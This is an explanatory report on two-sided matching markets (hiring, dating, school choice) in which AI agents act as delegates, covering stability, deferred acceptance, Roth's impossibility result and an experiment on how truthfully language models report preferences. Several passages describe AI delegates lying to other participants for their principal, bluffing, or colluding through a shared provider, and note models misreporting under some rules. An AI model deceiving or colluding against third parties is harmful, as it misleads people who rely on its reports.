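# AI agents on both sides of a matching market: misrepresentation, congestion, collusion and faithful delegation

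## What is a matching market, and what do AI agents do in it?

A matching market is one in which participants must both choose and be chosen. Nobody can buy a job at a particular firm or a place at a particular school, because the firm or school must also choose them. Hiring, dating and school admissions are examples. Money changes hands in some of these markets, but price alone does not determine who is matched with whom.

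The theory of such markets goes back to 1962, when David Gale and Lloyd Shapley asked how to pair up two groups so that no two people would rather leave their partners for each other. Economists have since applied their answer to matching junior doctors with hospitals and pupils with schools. Gale and Shapley had in mind people who speak for themselves, but as of late 2026 many job seekers and employers, and some people looking for a romantic partner, let AI do part of the choosing. In at least one hiring service, an AI agent for the candidate deals directly with an AI agent for the employer.

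### Stable matchings

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies markets in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) make the choices. It starts from the simplest model of a two-sided market, with workers on one side and firms on the other. Each worker takes at most one job, and each firm hires at most one worker. Workers rank the firms, without ties, and the option of taking no job. Firms rank the workers and the option of hiring no one. A partner is acceptable if the participant prefers that partner to staying unmatched.

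A matching is a list of who is paired with whom. It is individually rational if nobody has an unacceptable partner, meaning one they would walk away from. A blocking pair is a worker and a firm who are not matched to each other but would each prefer the other to their current partner, or to having none. They can undo the matching by pairing up with each other. A matching is stable if it is individually rational and has no blocking pair.

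Stability matters in practice because people who prefer each other to their assigned matches do contact each other. Hoshino and colleagues cite the economist Alvin Roth's conclusion that a central matching scheme almost has to produce stable outcomes to succeed. They also cite reports that early unofficial offers and informal deals declined in labour markets and school systems after they adopted stable procedures.

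A market with two workers, w1 and w2, and two firms, f1 and f2, is enough to show most of what follows. Each worker would rather match with either firm than stay unmatched, and each firm would rather match with either worker than stay unmatched.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1 | f2 |
| w2 | f2 | f1 |
| f1 | w2 | w1 |
| f2 | w1 | w2 |

The workers want different firms and the firms want different workers, so the workers do not compete with each other. The conflict is between workers and firms, because w1 wants f1 but f1 wants w2.

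Seven matchings are possible. One leaves everybody unmatched, and four contain a single pair. These five are unstable because in each, at least one worker and one firm are unmatched but would rather be matched with each other. Only the two complete matchings could be stable.

- **Best for workers:** w1 with f1, and w2 with f2. Both workers have their first choice, so neither has any reason to join a blocking pair. Both firms have their second choice.
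- **Best for firms:** w1 with f2, and w2 with f1. Now both firms have their first choice and no reason to move, and both workers have their second.

Both matchings are stable. Stability rules out many other matchings, but it doesn't settle which side should get the one it prefers, and the two sides of this market have opposite preferences. In an organised market, the procedure determines which matching is chosen.

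### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley's procedure, deferred acceptance, always finds a stable matching. One side makes proposals and the other receives them. When workers propose, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Each worker proposes to the firm at the top of her list.
2. Each firm looks at its new proposals together with any it already holds, keeps the best acceptable one and rejects the others. It does not yet commit itself.
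3. Each rejected worker proposes to the next acceptable firm on her list, and the firms repeat step 2.
4. When no rejected worker has an acceptable firm left to try, the firms accept the proposals they hold.

In the four-participant market this takes one round. Worker w1 proposes to f1 and w2 proposes to f2. Each firm holds the only proposal it has, and the procedure ends with the matching that is best for workers. If the firms propose instead, with everyone's preferences unchanged, f1 proposes to w2 and f2 proposes to w1. Each worker holds the only proposal they have, and the result is the matching that is best for firms.

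Neither run contains a rejection, but rejections largely determine the matches in larger markets. If w1 instead ranks f2 over f1, with the other rankings unchanged, both workers want f2 most. With workers proposing, both go to f2 in the first round. Firm f2 prefers w1, so it holds her proposal and rejects w2. In the second round, w2 proposes to f1, which holds her proposal because it has no other. The procedure ends with w1 at f2 and w2 at f1.

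The procedure must stop, because no worker proposes to the same firm twice. Its result is also stable. Suppose that at the end some worker prefers a firm to her partner. She proposed to firms in order of preference, so she must have already proposed to that firm, and it must have rejected her because she was unacceptable or because it had a better proposal. A firm only replaces the proposal it holds with a better one, so it still does not want her in place of what it has, and the two cannot form a blocking pair.

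Gale and Shapley proved that deferred acceptance always produces the stable matching that every proposer likes best, which is also the stable matching that every receiver likes least. The four-participant market is a small example of this.

Stability can disadvantage even the proposers, because a matching with a blocking pair might give some of them a better match and none of them a worse one. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of students in New York City, where students propose to schools, could have had a school they ranked higher.

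The procedure uses the rankings that participants submit, which may differ from their true preferences. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. Participants can then rank truthfully without guessing what anyone else will do. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the proposing side. Roughly, if workers propose, a worker risks nothing by trying her favourite firm first, because a rejection there does not hurt her chances with firms further down her list. Deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for the receiving side, and Roth proved that no rule can be both stable and strategy-proof for everyone.

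### With and without a clearinghouse

Deferred acceptance needs somebody to run it. In schemes for hospital residents and school places, this is a clearinghouse, a central body that collects the rankings and computes the match by a published rule.

Most hiring and nearly all dating happen without a clearinghouse. In a decentralised market, participants search, write to each other, make offers and wait for replies, and no one collects everyone's full rankings. The matching therefore depends on timing and patience instead of a published rule. In the four-participant market, if both workers write first and each firm accepts the offer it receives, the result is the matching the workers prefer, whereas if the firms move first, the result is the one the firms prefer. But f1 might also wait a week to answer w1, hoping to hear from w2, and w1 might give up and settle for f2.

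Blocking pairs can also last in such a market because the two people never find each other. When approaching someone takes little effort, people may receive more approaches than they can properly consider, which economists call congestion.

Strategy-proofness does not clearly apply here either. It is a property of a rule that turns reported preferences into matches, and a decentralised market has no such rule and no official form for reporting preferences. The other side can infer something about a participant's preferences from a cover letter, a stated salary expectation or a two-day delay in replying, and the participant can adjust any of these to misrepresent those preferences.

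### Principals, delegates and providers

In matching theory, an "agent" is any participant. In economics and law, it is someone who acts on behalf of another, and computer science has largely kept that second meaning for software. To avoid confusion, we call the person or organisation with a stake in the match the principal, and the AI agent that acts for it the delegate. The provider is the company that builds or runs the delegate. A shared provider runs delegates for several principals in the same market, sometimes on opposite sides of it.

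When delegates arrange a match, a delegate may fail to follow its principal's preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract: nobody can list in advance what they would want in every situation, so an AI agent's choices will differ from its user's preferences somewhere. In a matching market, the error also affects other participants. Suppose that w1's delegate made a mistake when it ranked f2 first in the run above, and that she really prefers f1. She ends up with her second choice. So does w2, whose delegate made no mistake, while both firms do better than they would have done without the error. The outcome is also one of the two stable matchings under everyone's true preferences, so there is no blocking pair to reveal the error, and w1 may never learn of it.

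Other failures arise between delegates, even when each understands its principal perfectly. Two delegates may bluff each other out of a match that both principals wanted, or collude at someone else's expense. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a bargainer can gain by sending a representative with different incentives. The representative who helps is usually less desperate for a deal. A human representative already has a character, but a principal could in theory set an AI delegate's preferences almost at will. Hadfield and Koh warn that if every principal makes its delegate a little more stubborn than the last one, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from agreeing.

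The market as a whole can also fail, even when no single delegate is at fault. An applicant's delegate that sends fifty more applications may be doing what the applicant wants, but when every delegate does this, employers receive more applications than they can read. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether AI agents that search on people's behalf would cause enough congestion to cancel the benefits of easier search.

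Distinguishing these failures is useful because fixing one may not help with the others. For example, an agent that better understands its principal's preferences will not reduce the number of applications, and might well increase it.

### Faithful and truthful

A faithful delegate pursues its principal's own interests, and it can do this well while misleading everybody else. Its reports are truthful only if they state the principal's real preferences. The delegate owes faithfulness to its principal, but any duty it has to report truthfully is to the market.

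Suppose w1 prefers f1, but her delegate tells f2 that f2 is her first choice, to keep that offer open while f1 decides. The delegate is faithful to w1 even though it is lying, because it is acting in her interest. A delegate that refused to lie would be truthful, but w1 would be worse off if f2 then lost interest. A delegate that wrongly believes w1 prefers f2 will also submit a false ranking, but without intending to deceive anyone. A clearinghouse that receives "f2, then f1" cannot tell whether the ranking is a mistake or a deliberate misreport.

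Whether the two aims conflict depends on the rules and on which side the principal is on. When workers propose in deferred acceptance, w1 can never gain from a false ranking, so a faithful delegate for w1 can do no better than report truthfully. If everyone reports truthfully, firm f1 gets w1, its second choice. A false ranking might get it w2 instead, so a delegate for f1 has a reason to look for one. In a decentralised market, neither side is guaranteed that honesty is its best strategy.

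Hadfield and Koh describe the "alignment problem" as the difficulty that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is really optimising. Even if someone solved it, so that every delegate faithfully did what its principal wanted, lying might still be common in the market.

### Hiring and dating in late 2026

How much of this is already happening depends on what counts as a delegate. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) usefully distinguishes between drafting a recruiter's message and deciding who receives it. A chatbot that polishes a cover letter is a drafting aid, because a person reads the text and decides whether to send it. A delegate takes at least some steps alone, such as searching, screening or rejecting. Surveys of "AI use" tend not to separate drafting aids from delegates.

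On the employer side, half of human-resources executives were using AI in hiring by November 2025, according to Ipsos and Google research reported in *Study* (Mallett, 2025). The tools have since taken on more of the work. In September 2026 LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2, an agent for recruiters that finds candidates, rates applicants and carries out pre-screening (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*). LinkedIn says that more than 20,000 companies use its agentic hiring tools, and that a recruiter who works with the assistant looks at 83% fewer profiles before finding a qualified candidate. These figures do not show that the hires are any better, but they do suggest that software now determines which candidates a recruiter never sees, even where the recruiter still decides whom to contact. Some employers also use AI interviews and automatic rejections, which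 Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, counts among the things that are eroding applicants' trust.

Job seekers also use AI widely, though more of their use looks like drafting. More than half of Australian workers use AI to land their next job, according to a report by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley, covered in The Global Recruiter's *More Than Half of Australian Workers Are Using AI* (2026). That could mean anything from fixing a CV's grammar to handing over the whole search. In *AI-kapprustning på arbetsmarknaden* (Colliander, 2026), Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, describes applicants who flood every opening with AI-written applications and employers who use AI to sift them out. Some agents also search on their own. In September 2026, the job-search site HiringCafe launched a free one that looks through millions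 of openings for its user. *HiringCafe lands $6.8M to fix the broken job hunt* (Adebayo, 2026) reports the company's claim of 2 million monthly users, but that number is for the whole site, and it is unclear how many of them use the agent.

Jack & Jill, a London company, runs the service that comes closest to having delegates on both sides. Its agent Jack works for candidates and learns what they want through voice calls, email and WhatsApp. Its agent Jill works for employers and asks them what success in the role would mean. The two agents negotiate, and if both judge the match worthwhile, the candidate meets the hiring manager without filling in an application. Because one company runs both agents, it is a shared provider in the strict sense.

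*Jack & Jill raises $40M* (Dina, 2026) gives company figures showing that by September 2026 Jack had spoken to 350,000 people, Jill had worked with 5,000 businesses, and together they had arranged 25,000 interviews. At most about 7% of those people can have got an interview this way, and fewer if some had several. Dina notes that the company has not disclosed how many interviews led to a job. So agents that deal with each other over real vacancies are a working business, but there is no public evidence yet on how good their matches are.

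Dating is further behind. People there most often use AI to draft messages to possible partners and interpret the replies, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). The big apps have added similar features. Tinder suggests profiles that suit a user's interests, and Hinge offers opening lines. In all of these uses, a person still chooses whom to approach and sends the message.

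Some AI on dating apps acts alone, not as anyone's delegate. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users, on which three in four profiles were AI. Those personas had no principal looking for a partner, so they cannot be judged on how well they represented one.

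AI matchmakers come closer to delegation. On the app Known, a user talks for about 15 minutes to an AI voice that asks about their upbringing, past relationships and what they are looking for. The app later proposes one person and explains in writing why the two might suit each other. This process looks more like a small clearinghouse with no published matching rule than like two agents bargaining for their users, and the user makes the final decision. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes one user, Marie Lansley of San Francisco, who waited weeks for a match, found that the person was not her type, and was not keen to pay the US$15 it cost to meet.

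## Would a faithful delegate tell the truth?

Under deferred acceptance, a faithful delegate on the proposing side can tell the truth without disadvantaging its principal. A delegate on the receiving side may do best by submitting a false list, even if it understands its principal perfectly and wants only what is good for the principal. Another stable rule may shift this incentive to misreport to the other side but cannot remove it.

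### Why no stable rule makes everyone honest

Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no stable rule is strategy-proof for both sides. The market of w1, w2, f1 and f2 is enough to prove this. When everyone in it reports truthfully, a stable rule must produce either the workers' favourite matching (w1 with f1, w2 with f2) or the firms' favourite (w1 with f2, w2 with f1).

Suppose the rule produces the workers' favourite stable matching, as deferred acceptance does when workers propose. Firm f1 then gets w1, its second choice. Its delegate can do better by listing only w2. This lie is called a truncation because it keeps the true order but cuts the list short. Now f1 can be matched only with w2 or nobody. If f1 had nobody, w2 would have to be with f2, because otherwise w2 and f1 would form a blocking pair. But then w1 would have nobody, and w1 and f2 would form a blocking pair,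 because f2 prefers w1 to w2. So every stable rule must now match f1 with w2, its first choice, and w1 with f2.

Now suppose the rule produces the firms' favourite matching when everyone is truthful. Worker w1 gets f2, her second choice. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that she gets f1 if her delegate lists only f1. Somebody can therefore gain by lying whichever matching the rule produces, which proves the theorem. Tossing a coin between the two matchings does not help, because truncating f1's list turns its even chance of getting w2 into a certainty.

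Roth's proof uses three participants on each side. He starts from a model in which everyone must have a partner, so participants can reorder their preference lists but cannot shorten them.

The lie works by starting a chain of rejections. Workers propose, and w1 starts with f1, which rejects her. She then proposes to f2, which drops w2 for her, and w2 proposes to f1, which accepts. Firm f2 also gets its first choice, although its delegate told the truth, and both workers are worse off because of f1's lie.

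Roth also showed that a receiver never gains by misstating its first choice. Receivers can only accept or reject, and nobody gains by rejecting the partner they want most. But for every lower place on the list, each stable rule gives somebody in some market a reason to lie about it.

A designer who insists on honesty from both sides has to give up stability. One way to get honesty is to let the workers choose in turn and ignore the firms' reports. Nobody then has any reason to lie, but the match can be unstable. If w2 chooses first and takes f2, while w1 wanted f2 and f2 preferred w1, then w1 and f2 form a blocking pair. *Minimizing Instability in Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism Using A Linear Programming Approach* (Sugano, 2025) shows that with three students and three schools, any deterministic rule that is strategy-proof for both sides leaves at least two blocking pairs in the worst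 case.

The theorem also assumes that participants can submit any ranking they like. If exam scores fix the schools' rankings, schools have nothing to misreport, and no one can gain by lying under deferred acceptance with students proposing. Employers' rankings of candidates are rarely so easy to check. An employer with several vacancies may also gain from a false report even when employers propose.

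### When everyone holds out

f1 gains from truncating only because the workers are willing to go elsewhere. The table shows the outcomes in the same market, with workers proposing, as more delegates list only their principal's first choice.

| Who lists only a first choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | w1 with f1, w2 with f2 |
| f1 | w1 with f2, w2 with f1 |
| f1 and f2 | w1 with f2, w2 with f1 |
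| f1 and w1 | w2 with f2; w1 and f1 unmatched |
| All four | Nobody has a partner |

In the last case, w1 proposes to f1 and w2 proposes to f2. Both firms refuse and the procedure ends, leaving all four unmatched even though each would rather have any partner than none.

Faithful delegates who know the rule would not let this happen. When workers propose, listing only f1 is a dominated choice for w1 because it never gets her a better partner than the truth would and sometimes leaves her with none. Her delegate and w2's should therefore each list both firms. If the firms still list only their first choices, the workers get their second choices and everyone has a partner.

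That reasoning depends on knowing which side proposes. If firms propose, truncation can help w1 but not f1. Suppose the delegates know only that the rule is stable and that truthful reports would lead to either stable matching with equal probability. If w2 and f2 are truthful, w1 and f1 are in a game of chicken. If only one of them truncates, it gets its first choice. If both truncate, both go unmatched. Two faithful delegates can lose a match that both principals would have accepted, because each expected the other to report truthfully.

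A decentralised market may have no list to truncate, but a delegate can do much the same by declining an offer or letting it lapse. Roth treats this as the same problem, because participants reveal preferences through their actions and the question is still whether they have a reason to act straightforwardly, for instance by approaching their favourite first. After everyone has held out, a phone call might still repair the damage, but only if the delegates will go back to partners they have just refused and those partners are still free.

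### How much can a lie gain?

Roth's theorem shows that somebody can gain from lying in some markets, but not how often or by how much. In deferred acceptance, when each participant has one place to fill and everyone else is truthful, the best partner a receiver can get by lying is the one it would have had if its own side had proposed. A receiver that would get the same partner whichever side proposed therefore has nothing to gain from lying.

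*The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm* (Roth and Peranson, 1997) applies this idea to the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the clearinghouse that fills about 20,000 jobs a year for new doctors in the United States. It uses real lists from five years to compare the existing procedure, in which hospital programmes did most of the proposing, with a new one in which applicants proposed. Fewer than one applicant in 1,000 would have had a different match.

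The theory does not fit the NRMP exactly, because the NRMP has complications such as couples who want jobs near each other. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), Roth and Peranson therefore also tested truncation directly. They cut every applicant's list just above the job the applicant had obtained and ran the match again. They then restored the lists of those who had not got a better job, and repeated this until the number of remaining truncators stopped falling. With applicants proposing, at most nine applicants in any of the five years could have gained. The same test on the programmes found that at most 36 of the 3,000 to 4,000 could have gained in any year, and a closer look at the year with 36 lowered that figure to 22.

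Participants may already have manipulated these lists, leaving little more to gain, so Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. They made the preferences independent of one another, which tends to leave more room for lying. When everyone could rank everyone, over 90% of applicants in a market of 1,000 had different partners depending on which side proposed. When each applicant could interview for only 15 jobs, the share fell below 0.1% in markets of more than 10,000. In a market of about 100 jobs with ten interviews each, it was about 2%.

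Short lists matter because a lie helps the liar only if the chain of rejections it starts comes back to them. In the four-participant market, the chain can only come back to the liar. In a large market with short lists, it is more likely to end at a vacant job or with an applicant who has nowhere left to apply.

*Strategic Aspects of Stable Matching Markets* (Hosseini and Pathak, 2024) reports that Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian proved in 2005 that market size explains the pattern Roth and Peranson had found. The survey also cites several results, including Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak's 2009 work, showing that participants in suitable large markets do almost equally well in every stable matching. In such markets, a lie that moves the market from one stable matching to another gains very little.

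A small imbalance between the sides can have a similar effect. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (Mauras, Prałat and Vetta, 2025) gives a new proof of a result that Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno published in 2017. When n doctors propose to n hospitals and both sides have random, complete lists, doctors on average get a partner whose place on their list is of order log n, while hospitals do much worse, at order n/log n. For n = 1,000, log n is about 7 and n/log n is about 145.

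Adding a single doctor reverses the advantage. Without that doctor, the procedure stops once every hospital has received a proposal. With the extra doctor, it can stop only when some doctor has been rejected by every hospital, and the many additional proposals let hospitals replace the doctors they hold with ones they prefer. Ashlagi and colleagues showed that hospitals have this advantage in every stable matching, whichever side proposes. The stable matchings are therefore much alike, and participants gain little by forcing a move from one to another.

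It is less clear how widely this result applies. *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2020) shows that a small imbalance gives the shorter side a marked advantage only if participants each have more than about log² n possible partners, or about 48 when n is 1,000. The paper argues that most real markets fall below this threshold. Lists that short are also a reason to expect few opportunities for lying, so each explanation covers some of the markets where the other fails. Mauras and colleagues also name correlated preferences as a reason for few stable matchings, and say that local structure has the opposite effect.

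### When participants don't know each other's preferences

These results count the participants who have more than one stable partner. That is the right count if everyone knows everyone's preferences, but participants in real markets don't. *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information* (Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) shows that without that knowledge, a participant can gain by lying even when only one matching is stable.

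In their main example, three firms propose to three workers under deferred acceptance. Each worker values their first choice at 5, their second at 2, their third at 1 and no job at 0.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2 | f1 | f3 |
| w2 | f1 | f2 | f3 |
| w3 | f2 | f1 | f3 |
| f1 | w1 | w3 | w2 |
| f2 | w2 | w1 or w3 | w3 or w1 |
| f3 | w3 | w2 | w1 |

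The workers do not know whether f2 prefers w1 to w3 or the reverse, and the two are equally likely. In either case, the stable matching pairs w1 with f1, w2 with f2 and w3 with f3, and the workers get 2, 2 and 1.

Now suppose w1 and w3 both remove f1 from their lists. Both refuse f1, so it makes an offer to w2, who leaves f2 to accept. Firm f2 then takes whichever of w1 and w3 it prefers, and the other gets f3. Worker w2 gets 5 for certain, while w1 and w3 each have an even chance of 5 or 1, an average of 3. All three workers expect to do better than if they all told the truth. If w1 put f1 back on her list, she would get f1 for certain, which is worth only 2, so she has no reason to go back to telling the truth, and neither does w3.

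The result is unstable, because f1 and the worker who ends up with f3 would rather have each other. To reach it, workers w1 and w3 remove a firm from the middle of their lists and keep f3 as a fallback, instead of truncating their lists. *Truncation strategies in matching markets* (Roth and Rothblum, 1999) studies a class of uncertain markets in which some truncation is always among the best replies, but that is not so here.

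Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium in this market, so no worker gains by lying alone. If only w1 dropped f1, she would end up with f3. Each worker has reason to lie only if she expects the other to lie too.

Adding a few participants can spread such effects widely. Fernandez and colleagues start with a market of n firms and n workers, where each side agrees on how to rank the other, and add k firms and k workers along with some uncertainty. They can choose the newcomers' preferences so that, in one equilibrium, n − k − 1 of the original workers get a firm k places better than their stable partner. In a market of 1,000 firms and 1,000 workers, adding ten of each could get 989 of the original workers a firm ten places better.

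These are constructed cases, and the paper does not estimate how common they are. It also finds reassuring cases, such as when all firms rank the workers in the same order. The stable matching is then the only equilibrium outcome, even if the workers do not know that order. Still, Fernandez and colleagues warn that large numbers and an imbalance between the sides may not guarantee stable results when information is incomplete.

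### Delegates that can compute and pool data

Finding a good lie was never very hard, so easy access to computation changes less than one might expect. Hosseini and Pathak report that if a receiver knows everyone's lists, an algorithm can find its best reordering in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the market. The best reordering never requires moving more than one name. They also describe stable rules under which it is NP-complete to decide whether a participant can gain by lying, so no known method is fast in every case. But this difficulty offers protection only in the hardest cases, and in some markets every stable rule is easy to manipulate.

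Would-be liars have usually lacked information. Suppose f1 does not know whether w2 would ever work there. If w2 would, f1 gets its first choice by truncating its list. If not, truncating leaves f1 with nobody, when a truthful list would have secured w1. If f1 values w1 80% as much as w2, lying is worthwhile only if f1 is more than 80% sure that w2 would accept. Roth and Peranson had this risk in mind when they concluded that lying to the NRMP was far more likely to hurt than to help.

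A provider with data on thousands of participants could estimate that probability well, and one that also ran w2's delegate might know the answer. Pooled data would therefore probably make lying safer for those who stand to gain from it. This is an inference, because the theorems and simulations here concern idealised participants, and none of these studies tested AI delegates with pooled data.

Better information would not by itself create more opportunities. Even if every programme in the NRMP had known every list, at most a few dozen could have gained by truncating. Longer lists might create more opportunities, though. Roth and Peranson traced the small gains to the cost of interviews, which keeps lists short. If delegates can interview and screen at almost no cost, lists may get longer, and in the simulations with full lists most applicants had more than one stable partner. Imbalance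 and shared tastes would still limit the gains, so the size of this effect is uncertain, and no source here measures it.

Several well-informed delegates may also leave the people they represent worse off than truthful reporting would. Hosseini and Pathak give an example with four participants on each side in which two receivers both get their second choice when everyone reports truthfully. Either could get her first choice if she alone reordered her list, but if both do, both get their third. Receivers who truncate their lists at their best stable partner avoid this problem. Delegates that could coordinate might avoid it too, but that raises the separate question of collusion.

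### Delegates that lie only when it pays

Standard game theory does little to predict the outcome when all delegates are clever and well informed. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, recall an earlier result that any matching without unacceptable partners can be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. In the four-participant market, this covers all seven possible matchings. This includes the matching in which nobody has a partner, because if all four delegates submit empty lists, no single delegate can gain by adding a name.

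Bailey and Tovey reply that such equilibria rely on pointless lies. They assume that participants are "minimally dishonest", an idea also known as partial honesty. A participant will lie to get a better partner, but never tells a bigger lie than it needs to. They measure a lie by the number of pairs of options that the report puts in the wrong order, with staying unmatched as one of the options. When f1 truncates its list to w2, it ranks staying unmatched above w1, which puts one pair in the wrong order.

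This small preference for honesty removes most of the equilibria. Bailey and Tovey prove that at least one equilibrium always remains, and that in every one that does, the proposers are completely truthful and the result is the stable matching that the receivers like best. In the four-participant market with workers proposing, exactly one firm truncates. Once f1 truncates, f2 gets its first choice without lying, so a minimally dishonest f2 tells the truth.

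Telling the truth whenever a lie would gain nothing is an attractive property in a delegate because it need not conflict with faithfulness. It does not hurt the principal, at least when the delegate can tell which lies would gain something. If every delegate behaved this way and the market settled into equilibrium, the matching would be stable under everyone's true preferences, and nobody would lose a partner by holding out pointlessly.

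It would not make everyone honest, however, and it would undo the advantage of proposing. If the firms' delegates knew enough to lie well, a clearinghouse that lets workers propose in order to favour them would produce the matching that firms prefer. In a market like the NRMP this would affect very few people, but in a small, balanced market with long preference lists it could affect most of them.

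The proof also assumes that everyone knows everyone's true preferences, so it does not rule out the unstable equilibria that Fernandez and colleagues found. Bailey and Tovey justify their assumption about honesty with evidence that people dislike lying. Whether AI delegates share that reluctance depends on how their providers train and instruct them, and only experiments can show how truthfully they report.

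## How truthfully do AI agents report in matching mechanisms?

Language models mostly submit the ranking they are given when the matching rule gives them no reason to lie, and they do so more reliably than people. The main evidence is an experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, which tested only the proposing side. That side cannot gain from lying under deferred acceptance. The models lied far more under a rule that rewards lying, but they also lied under some rules where it did not help them.

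### The experiment

Each market had five proposers and five receivers, and each could have only one partner. Every model saw everyone's preferences and was told to get a partner as high as possible on its own list. Knowing everyone's preferences makes a profitable lie easier to find than in most real markets, and the paper treats this setup as the hardest test for a mechanism.

Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of 210 settings, which produced 21,000 matchings. The prompts cast the participants as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Each of these three scenarios was combined with five sets of preferences, two models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), and seven matching procedures (five mechanisms and two kinds of free negotiation). Because the trials repeat five small markets many times, they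 are better evidence of how consistently the two models behave than of how they would do in other markets.

### Five rules in one market

The mechanisms can treat the same participants differently, as one of the five sets of preferences shows. Here the proposers are workers and the receivers are firms.

| Worker | Ranking of firms | Firm | Ranking of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f3, f4, f2, f5 | f1 | w2, w4, w1, w5, w3 |
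| w2 | f2, f4, f1, f5, f3 | f2 | w4, w1, w2, w3, w5 |
| w3 | f4, f1, f2, f3, f5 | f3 | w3, w2, w4, w5, w1 |
| w4 | f3, f1, f2, f5, f4 | f4 | w4, w5, w3, w2, w1 |
| w5 | f3, f2, f1, f4, f5 | f5 | w1, w3, w2, w5, w4 |

In deferred acceptance, workers propose and each firm holds its best offer so far. Both w4 and w5 want f3, which rejects w5. Her later proposals start a long chain of rejections, and no worker ends up with her first or second choice.

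**Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.** This variant, devised by the economist Onur Kesten, looks for workers who held a place, kept someone else out of it, and then lost it. It strikes that firm from the worker's list and runs the procedure again. Here, w1's temporary hold on f1 keeps the chain of rejections going. Once the rule strikes f2 and then f1 from her list, the other four workers all get better jobs and w1 still ends up at f5.

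In the **Boston mechanism**, workers apply in order of preference, as in deferred acceptance, but every acceptance is immediately final. The city of Boston used it to assign school places. A worker whose first choice rejects her may find her second choice already full.

In **random serial dictatorship**, a computer puts the workers in random order. Each worker in turn gets the firm she ranks highest among those still available. The firms' rankings of workers don't affect the match.

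In **top trading cycles**, each worker points to her favourite firm and each firm to its favourite worker, which always creates at least one closed loop. Every worker in a loop gets the firm she points to, and the remaining workers and firms repeat the process. In this market w3 is f3's favourite but wants f4, while w4 is f4's favourite but wants f3, so w3 gets f4 and w4 gets f3.

If all five workers report truthfully, they get the following choices.

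| Rule | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 | Always stable? | Strategy-proof for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 5th | 3rd | 4th | 3rd | 4th | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted | 5th | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3rd | No | No |
| Boston | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st | 5th | No | No |
| Top trading cycles | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st | 5th | No | Yes |
| Random serial dictatorship | Depends on the draw | | | | | No | Yes |

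Stability leaves the workers worse off here. Every rule except deferred acceptance gives an efficient matching, meaning that no worker could do better without another doing worse. But the efficient matchings in the table leave blocking pairs. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, for example, f1 is matched with w5, although f1 and w1 would both prefer to be matched with each other.

### Rules against free negotiation

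In the two negotiated markets, the models exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. In one market, a computer paired proposers and receivers at random each round. In the other, proposers chose whom to write to. A proposer could chat or apply, and a receiver had to accept or reject each application. Acceptance took both out of the market, so a receiver could not switch to a better applicant in a later round.

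Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while randomly paired negotiation never exceeded 60%. When proposers could choose whom to approach, the rate stayed below 70% in most settings but reached 99% or 100% in three. Random serial dictatorship gave an efficient matching in at least 99% of trials in every setting, and randomly paired negotiation in at most 46%. But with one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 reached an efficient matching in 84% to 93% of trials when proposers could choose whom to approach, at least as often as under top trading cycles or the efficiency-adjusted rule.

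A clearinghouse usually helped, and the random pairing probably accounts for much of the gap. The second version is the fairer comparison because few real markets force people to talk to a stranger each round.

### Models and people

Hoshino and colleagues counted a report as truthful only if the whole list matched the one in the prompt. For two of the rules, they could compare the models with people because they used preferences and instructions from a laboratory experiment in *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024). The first two rows below cover the two sets of preferences used in that comparison. The third row compares the models with earlier human experiments that used different instructions, so it is only a rough guide.

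| Rule | Truthful reports, models | Truthful reports, people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | 45–55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | 87% | 65–70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The models were more truthful than people under all three rules. They were more honest under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not; people showed the opposite pattern. Hoshino and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are closer to the rational participants of economic theory.

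The human half of that contrast is less certain. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) tested parents, who make these choices in real life, and found that they often misreported under both rules, with no significant difference between the two. Human rates also vary a lot between experiments. Hoshino and colleagues cite a review that puts truth-telling under deferred acceptance between 30% and 70%, and one study that found 72%. Even the highest of these is well below 95%, so the models' lead under deferred acceptance looks solid.

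In the paper's appendix, the sample prompt for deferred acceptance repeats the description of the efficiency-adjusted rule word for word. If the models had read the same text in both conditions, they should have been about equally truthful in both. Their truthfulness differed in nearly every setting, so the mistake is probably in the appendix and not in the experiment. But the exact wording of the deferred acceptance prompt, the most important condition, remains unknown.

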